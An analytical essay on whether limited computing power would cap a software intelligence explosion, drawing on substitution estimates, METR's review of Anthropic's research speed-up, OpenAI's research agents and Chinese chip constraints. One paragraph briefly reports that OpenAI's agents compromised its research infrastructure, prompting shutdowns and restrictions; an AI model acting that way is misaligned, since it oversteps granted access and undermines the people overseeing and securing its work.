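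The same discussion contains a thought experiment that is harder for sceptics to answer. In it, a company has all of OpenAI's chips, but its staff are aliens who think ten times more slowly, and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would presumably make much slower progress. If replacing the aliens with today's staff would speed up progress a lot, it would be a strange coincidence for the gains to stop just above the present human level.

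Davidson replied that researchers today ask for more chips, whereas on the sceptical view the aliens would not, because they could not use the chips they already had. Chips might therefore have become scarce only recently. But he thought the aliens probably could use more, by having a program search through network designs. He thought the example was probably the best argument against a ceiling based on near-frontier experiments, though not a decisive one.

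### What AI companies' spending reveals

Companies' own choices might show how replaceable the inputs are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute for the progress it wanted, which implies:

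compute per researcher = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

Suppose wages stay the same and computing becomes ten times cheaper. If σ is 0.5, a company buys 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, so its computing bill per researcher falls by about two-thirds. If σ is 2, it buys 100 times as much, and the bill per researcher rises tenfold. So if companies spend a growing share of their money on compute as it gets cheaper, they are treating it as a substitute for labour.

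Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways, measuring the input other than labour first as research compute in FLOP and then as the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support. Labour and the other input are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute.

| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
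|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first method suggests that researchers can easily replace computing power, while the second suggests that they cannot replace experiments at all. The second method's estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, a laboratory with a fixed number of experiments gains nothing from extra researchers.

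The two results differ because, relative to wages, the price of a FLOP fell sharply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew, which looks like substitution between compute and researchers. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a larger share on these experiments, as they would if researchers could not replace them.

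Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they relied on one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation in the second calculation. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

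The case for substitution is also less robust than it first appears. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the value of 0.89 is below 1. It corresponds to ρ = −0.12 and, with α = 0.5, a ceiling of around 300×. They also note that if raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but the adjustment changes it enormously. This is evidence against the first method, but it doesn't prove that the second is correct.

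Chan and 21 co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and critics of rapid AI development, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They interpret Whitfill and Wu as finding that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. It is unclear whether experiments do need this. Small experiments may reveal little about large models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from some very small ones and might learn to do it better.

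### Fixed computing power without a ceiling

Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, a shortage of experiment compute makes an explosion harder. Doubling labour alone then produces less than twice as much research effort, so the condition r > 1 becomes:

r × labour's exponent > 1

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute has an exponent of about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour. This cuts their central estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates also fall below the threshold of 1. With the labour exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, the language-model estimate would fall to 1.04. If r were about 4, as faster algorithmic progress might imply, it would stay above 1 even with a labour exponent of one-third.

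Spending is an imperfect guide to the exponents because it reflects what each input contributes only if companies can buy as much of both as they like at market prices. A company that can't find enough good researchers may spend most of its budget on chips even when another researcher would be worth more. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need.

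Weighing all this, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defined it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. The estimate of about 60% from his work with Houlden is for a weaker outcome, in which there is some acceleration after the initial jump. Forethought's model for that estimate also holds experiment compute constant.

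Davidson's range for ρ makes the stronger outcome difficult. With r = 1.89, a 100,000-fold improvement before progress falls back to its starting pace needs a ceiling of about 440×. At α = 0.5, that requires ρ to be above roughly −0.11, which excludes almost half of the range from −0.2 to 0. Experiments that use less compute could compensate, so much of the probability depends on whether researchers can keep learning what they need from smaller models.

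### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even with more chips, a large research staff would face limits because, as Shulman and Sandberg argued, some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Yet growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, replaces this assumption with a limit that rises as people develop better tools for dividing and coordinating work. If those tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, progress speeds up at first but does not keep accelerating.

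AIs doing research can share code and results instantly, and new copies need no training. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time gain in how many can work together, but not an unlimited one. Nobody has measured the limit. To find it, he suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to improve the GPT-2 training program and observing when additional agents stop helping.

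### If computing power drives algorithmic progress

Whitfill and colleagues explore the opposite extreme from a software explosion in their forecast of AI time horizons. In their model, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so adding researchers does nothing. In the long run, this gives:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth rate of experiment compute

If training and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

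They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The date when AI reaches a 50% success rate on tasks that take people a month would then move from 2029, on the earlier trend, to 2033. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed.

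The researchers tested the assumed link between training compute and capability by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, which supports the link but does not show that experiment compute causes algorithmic progress. Extra compute also seemed to help less in the largest models. If it does, the delays would be longer, and AI would become able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

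Adding human researchers to the model changed little. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But this check assumes that the number of staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, so it cannot show what would happen if automation multiplied research labour a thousandfold. Because the model rules out a software-only singularity, Whitfill and colleagues say that the forecast holds only until one begins.

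The forecast starts from a trend in which time horizons double every seven months, but Chan and colleagues estimate that they have doubled about every three months since 2024. If compute were the only driver, its growth rate should also have more than doubled, but training compute kept growing at a steady rate. Faster growth in experiment compute might explain part of the difference, and so might the arrival of reasoning models.

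Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the effect of experiment compute directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the algorithms. Random assignment would separate the effect of chips from that of talent, since the best researchers now tend to work where there are more chips. But testing whether the improvements also work at frontier scale would require a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

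## Evidence from inside AI companies and from chip-limited developers

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest substitutes are the records of companies whose researchers already work with AI and the progress of developers with few chips. Computing power has not stayed constant in either case, so both need careful interpretation.

### How companies divide their computing power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, trial runs and unreleased models.

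DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seems to have had a similar balance. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The run took 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which could supply 17.9 million chip-hours in a year. It therefore used about 16% of the cluster's annual capacity, and a smaller share of the capacity of all DeepSeek's chips.

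These figures complicate the economic estimates of how well researchers can replace chips. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third as large as training compute, whereas Epoch AI's estimate makes it about nine times as large as the final training runs. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since a training budget also covers failed and unreleased models. Changing the ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ, because they applied the same ratio to every company and year. But it would affect calculations that infer the importance of each input from spending, as Ho and Whitfill's did. Higher spending on experiments reduces the weight such calculations give to labour, which makes a software intelligence explosion harder.

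Anthropic has started to publish information of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures and gives a snapshot of each from inside the company: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to go further and disclose how fast their algorithms improve, how much of their research spending goes to people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outsiders could use those numbers to estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

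### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest look outsiders have had at AI-assisted research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models and offered a job to one member of the team, who declined.

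*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators did not try out the unreleased models. They did learn when each model became available to most employees. That date is better than the public release date for studying a feedback loop, because a model can help with research as soon as the staff have it.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4.

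From all the evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

Part of the increase may reflect a slow start. Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rate look more impressive. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, five months after OpenAI's, so the baseline includes a period when it was catching up with a new method.

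Progress across the industry had also sped up once before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of them, a pair of straight lines fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A doubling of the pace is therefore not by itself evidence that AI is improving AI, and the faster pace may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

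### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This agrees with Kaplan's statement that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. The team thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. The 80% figure is a very uncertain judgement. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

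Remarks by two of the researchers interviewed suggest that a shortage of labour had been holding back research at Anthropic. One said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so some experiments never happened, but that people with AI help now tried many more. The other thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. If chips had been the only constraint, faster coding would just have lengthened the queue for them.

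Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic redacted important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress are at the top of Cunningham and colleagues' list. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

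Experiment compute remains a possible explanation even after training compute is ruled out. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Steady growth would not explain a change of pace. But if Anthropic gave a growing share of its chips to research, or bought chips faster than before, its researchers could have tested more ideas without any help from AI.

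Tadepalli argues that something like this probably happened. When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip available for experiments becomes more valuable, so a company has good reason to expand research compute in proportion. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

A simple case shows how. Suppose that AI doubles research labour, and that Anthropic responds by doubling research compute beyond its earlier trend. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress then speeds up by:

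2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.46 × 1.37 = 2

Labour contributes 55% of the gain, measured in doublings, and chips contribute 45%. If METR's 80% includes both, the part due to AI's labour alone is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

In a software intelligence explosion, there are no extra chips to buy, so the same doubling of labour would speed up progress by only 46%, or by less if experiments were already the bottleneck. Someone explaining what caused the company's speed-up could still fairly credit AI with the whole 80%, because without AI the company might not have wanted the extra chips.

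### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) drew the most striking conclusion from METR's finding. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She begins by asking how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress.

Better algorithms are only one source of progress. Suppose they used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute the other half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total growth, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a wider range of two to three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

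Labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. With compute fixed, making progress two to three times faster would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed, equal weights | Labour needed, Greenblatt's weights | Labour needed, equal weights and research compute at twice its old trend |
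|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 3.5× | 2× |
| 3× | 9× | 7.4× | 4.5× |

Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. The present gain in labour might therefore be about tenfold, which Cotra compares to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a bigger gain than ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results.

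In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure. But they voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. According to the last column of the table, a much smaller gain would be enough if research compute grew faster than its past trend.

Better models speed up the researchers, who then produce still better models sooner. Cotra writes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reaches a similar date and stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the same finding more narrowly, saying that METR saw no obvious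 bottlenecks over the next year.

Cotra's own argument gives one reason for caution. If AI must help more each month just to keep progress at twice its old rate, then progress can double in speed without yet compounding. Progress would compound only if the feedback loop passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that it was below that threshold.

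Another reason is that the effect of a tenfold gain in labour is weak evidence of what a much larger gain would do. In the constant-elasticity function, ten times as much labour makes research 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, the sceptics' value, and 3.2 times as fast if there is no ceiling. Both figures are close to Cotra's estimate of what has happened at Anthropic, and the two predictions become easy to tell apart only when automation has gone much further.

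The benchmarks are also nearing their limits. Anthropic's models already get the highest scores on many of the tests in the index, which makes further gains harder to measure. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up was similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said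 in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had done.

### Research agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more detail about what its agents do, although nobody outside the company has assessed the pace of its research as METR did at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's agents do 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Until June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than people. A second *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, updates the figures.

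| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Median researcher's daily use of AI, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |

The agents' abilities are uneven. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

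The unfinished tasks limit how much agents can speed up research. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the other 54% at their usual speed, research would be 1.9 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep the ones agents do badly. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

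Counts of code and experiments are even harder to interpret. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI increases the amount of code eightfold. In a formula that gives coding and everything else equal weight, output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8 times, and even that assumes the extra code is as useful as the old. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025. The increase followed the spread of coding agents, but the company also had much more computing power, and it does not try to separate the two causes. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

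Spending on agents makes the separation harder still. At $2,400 a day, the median researcher would use $600,000 of AI at list price in a year of 250 working days. The cost to OpenAI is lower, but usage on this scale still takes a lot of chips. Unlike hiring people, running more agents on a fixed stock of chips takes chips away from experiments, training or customers. More efficient algorithms would ease this conflict, as the growth models assume, but recent statistics come from a period when companies could avoid it by buying more chips.

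A security incident at OpenAI is one example of what happens when researchers suddenly have spare chips. In July, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down and then restricted a service it used for training. On 7 August it placed further limits on its Astra model. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%. The other models had been using about three times as many chips, so the total fell by only about 2%.

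The researchers clearly had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarce. But OpenAI was paying for the chips whether it used them or not, so even mediocre experiments were worth running. The figures show only that the chips were busy. To know whether a lack of chips was what limited progress, we would need to know how much those experiments added to it.

### Chinese developers and the shortage of chips

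American export controls have left Chinese developers with far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The gap between the countries as a whole may be smaller, since the United States had about five times as much computing power as China in Epoch AI's 2025 data on AI supercomputers. Neither comparison includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

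Yet Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap is still a matter of months. People often take this as proof that clever algorithms can replace chips. To see whether it is, we can work out how large a gap the shortage of chips would cause if both sides had equally good algorithms:

gap in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

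The *Rosetta Stone* estimates imply that effective compute at the frontier grows about 26-fold a year. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute would then be six months behind, and one with a fourteenth would be ten months behind. The actual gap is about what we would expect if chips mattered as much as the usual formula predicts and Chinese algorithms were no better than American ones. The gap looks small because effective compute at the frontier grows so fast. The calculation is rough, since a country's share of the world's chips is not the same as the size of its largest training run.

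Another problem with using China as a test is that its developers' computing power has been growing too, whereas a software intelligence explosion requires rapid progress when computing power stops growing. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips, whose supply grew at the same rate, would stay the same number of months behind indefinitely. Its progress would only show what happens when computing power is lower.

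They have nevertheless found ways to do more with each chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. It used four main methods:

- A Mixture of Experts design uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text.
- A compressed form of attention reduces the memory needed to keep track of earlier text.
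- Most of the multiplication uses 8-bit numbers.
- The training program lets chips calculate while they exchange data, which partly makes up for the slow connections.

By a standard approximation, DeepSeek's training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twelfth as much as Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on most of the benchmarks it tried. This is good evidence that skilled engineers can save a lot of computing power when they have to. But developers with plenty of chips also use Mixture of Experts and low-precision numbers, so these methods do not give a chip-limited company a lasting advantage.

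Distillation makes it hard to tell how much of the success came from better algorithms, because it benefits from the computing power used to train someone else's model. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

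If the American official is right, the Chinese record is mostly another measure of the catch-up rate, or how quickly a follower can copy a leader. Frontier companies would have nobody to copy if their own computing power stopped growing.

A tighter export rule may soon provide a better test. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American licence to export advanced chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including those outside China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. Some Chinese chips can fill the gap in running models. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports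 that Huawei's latest chips already handle substantial traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, which leaves more of DeepSeek's other chips free for training.

Moonshot's forecast suggests that its researchers could not soon make up for the lost chips with better methods, but it is only a forecast, and the company would benefit if the rule were relaxed. Longer waits between releases would not necessarily mean slower research. With half as many chips, the same training run takes twice as long, even if the researchers are improving their algorithms as quickly as before. Comparing the efficiency of Moonshot's next models with that of its earlier ones would show whether algorithmic progress had also slowed, if the company discloses how much compute it used and how much it learned from other companies' models.

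## Expert surveys and forecasts

Moonshot's forecast concerns a single company. In three surveys, AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers more generally how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if one of its inputs had been scarcer.

### Which inputs researchers thought mattered

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences about the inputs to AI progress, giving each researcher three of five inputs at random. For the hardware question, respondents read that computing had become 20 times cheaper in ten years, then imagined that it had become only five times cheaper, about half the fall on a logarithmic scale. For the algorithm question, they imagined half as much algorithmic progress, with conceptual insights perhaps half as frequent. The other three questions were about halving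 researchers' effort, the work put into training data, and funding.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the questions. It drew responses from 738 people, 17% of those contacted, but each person again saw only some of the questions. The table gives the median answers.

| Input halved | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Number of answers, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
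| Fall in the cost of computing | 50% | 64 | 60% |
| Algorithmic progress | 50% | 59 | 50% |
| Work on training data | 40% | 71 | 50% |
| Funding | 40% | 68 | 35% |
| Researcher effort | 30% | 71 | 25% |

The third and largest survey, in October 2023, drew responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents again thought cheaper computing had mattered most. Algorithmic progress, which had tied for first place in 2016, now ranked with researcher effort at the bottom. But the differences between inputs were modest, and Grace and colleagues thought the results counted against the popular idea that cheap computing is the dominant driver.

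Between the first survey and the third, companies made language models much better by making them much larger, and published graphs showing how performance rose with compute. Respondents had seen these graphs, so their growing emphasis on hardware adds little evidence beyond the published trends. Few of them could have known how fast algorithms were improving inside the leading companies.

The wording may also have favoured hardware. In 2016, the instructions for the hardware question used 75% and 20% as sample answers, while those for algorithms, data and funding used only 20%. People tend to give higher estimates after seeing a higher number. The low score for researcher effort is hard to compare with the others, because halving the number of researchers is a single cut, while halving the rate at which computing gets cheaper causes a shortfall in computing that grows every year.

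The median 2022 answer for hardware, a 60% reduction in progress, is also surprisingly high. If progress were the sum of separate contributions, halving the growth of one input could reduce progress by at most half, and by that much only if that input had been responsible for all of it. Perhaps respondents thought that expensive computing would also have slowed the discovery of algorithms, as some of the evidence from training experiments suggests. They may instead have misread the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues received so many answers of exactly 0% and 100% that they suspected some respondents had misunderstood.

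An earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), asked experts what would happen if computing were unlimited. Just over half (51.2%) expected research to progress at least twice as fast, so the median answer was probably close to a doubling. That gain is small for unlimited computing, which suggests the experts saw people as the bottleneck, whereas the compute-bottleneck objection holds that chips are.

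The same experts gave a probability of more than 75% that training compute would keep growing for ten years at the pace OpenAI had measured in 2018, about tenfold a year. Since 2020 it has grown about fivefold a year. Experts in AI research were not especially good at forecasting compute, even though it is easier to observe than algorithmic progress.

### Opinions on the intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asked respondents to rate how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster within five years.

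| Probability that the argument is correct | 2016 (232 answers) | 2022 (386 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 25% | 20% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 26% |
| 41–60% | 22% | 21% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 26% |
| 81–100% | 12% | 7% |

The median answer was "about even chance" in both years, and again among the 299 people who answered in 2023. Respondents also estimated the chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of this happening within two years of that point and an 80% chance within 30 years.

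None of this shows which input they expected to drive it. "Research and development" includes research on chips, so people who expect AI to design better hardware and people who expect a software intelligence explosion could both agree with the argument.

The answers are also oddly steady. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If progress in AI changed their minds so much about when such machines would arrive, it might also have changed their minds about what would follow. Perhaps people answer that more abstract question based on their general attitude to the subject.

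Small changes in a question's wording can also have large effects on the answers. In 2016, AI Impacts asked some respondents when there would be an even chance that machines could replace AI researchers, and the median answer was in 50 years. It asked others for the probability that this would happen within 50 years, and the median answer was 10%. The gap suggests that researchers' opinions were not very firm about automating AI research, the step on which a software intelligence explosion depends.

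Recent surveys have focused on how much AI already helps people, not on whether a shortage of chips would limit automated research. The closest evidence on that question is METR's interviews at Anthropic and the survey of eight researchers that Davidson cites. Both rely on people imagining how their work would go under different conditions. METR (2026) warns that such answers can be badly wrong. In its early 2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller benefits from AI than any other group in its 2026 survey.

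### Cotra's 2020 forecast and its revision

Unlike surveys, forecasting models make their assumptions explicit. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Cotra for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" means transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra used Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power to estimate how much compute it would take to train a comparable AI with 2020 methods. She then projected the price of computing, spending on the largest training run, and algorithmic progress. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable when the compute it requires, which falls as algorithms improve, is no more than the largest training budget can buy. Her median estimate for that date was about 2050.

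This was the old argument from hardware with a small correction for software. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, or reduce it by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Later estimates of this rate for language models are much higher. To see how much this difference matters, suppose that transformative AI would have needed 3 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods, ten billion times the compute used to train GPT-3. Suppose also that computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two years, both close to Cotra's assumptions.

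| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Requirement met | Change in date if the requirement is wrong by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 2.5× | 2046 | 5 years |
| 3× | 5.6× | 2033 | 2.7 years |
| 6× | 11× | 2030 | 1.9 years |

With the same chips and budgets, assuming faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward by up to 16 years. It also makes errors in the brain estimate matter less. The example is only illustrative, since real spending on training has grown faster than it assumes and algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate.

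In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, largely because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, and that training one might take less compute than she had assumed. Her extrapolation of November 2026 from Anthropic's progress doesn't use comparisons with the human brain.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reran Cotra's 2020 model after replacing some of her figures with predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest. Most of the difference in the resulting dates came from two hardware inputs, the future price of computing and the growth of spending on the largest training run. By the time of the analysis, both Cotra's and the tournament's forecasts of computing per dollar had already proved inaccurate. The tournament's best forecasters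 also expected transformative AI later than the date the model produced from their own inputs, so they presumably doubted the model itself.

Such models differ in how they connect hardware and algorithmic progress. Cotra's model and an interactive model from Epoch AI have separate inputs for algorithmic progress, investment and hardware efficiency. This makes the role of each easy to see, but a user who slows hardware progress must decide separately whether to slow algorithmic progress too. Whitfill and colleagues instead make algorithmic progress depend on the compute used for experiments. METR (2025) combines hardware and algorithms into a single measure of effective compute, which makes it easy to extrapolate a trend but cannot be used to predict what would happen if one of them stopped improving.

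### How much slowing one input would delay AI

In late 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). This share covers experiments, data generation, training better models, and the AI agents that help with any of these. They roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

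A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap, 66% of computing power goes to improving capabilities, so the cap would cut it by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's supply of AI chips, the capped amount would return to its original level after:

log 4.4 ÷ log 3.3 = 1.24 years

Anyone who assumed that computing power determines the pace would therefore get an estimate of roughly a year. The estimate also depends on an invented starting share. If the company had been using 33% instead of 66%, the same calculation would give eight months.

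Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether labour or experiments are the bottleneck, because the cap restricts AI researchers as well as the experiments they run. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting experiment compute alone by a factor of 4.4 would roughly halve the pace of software progress. If AI agents did all the research and also lost the same share of their chips, the pace would fall to less than a quarter of what it was.

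The group expected far less from Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that a six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run can start with better methods.

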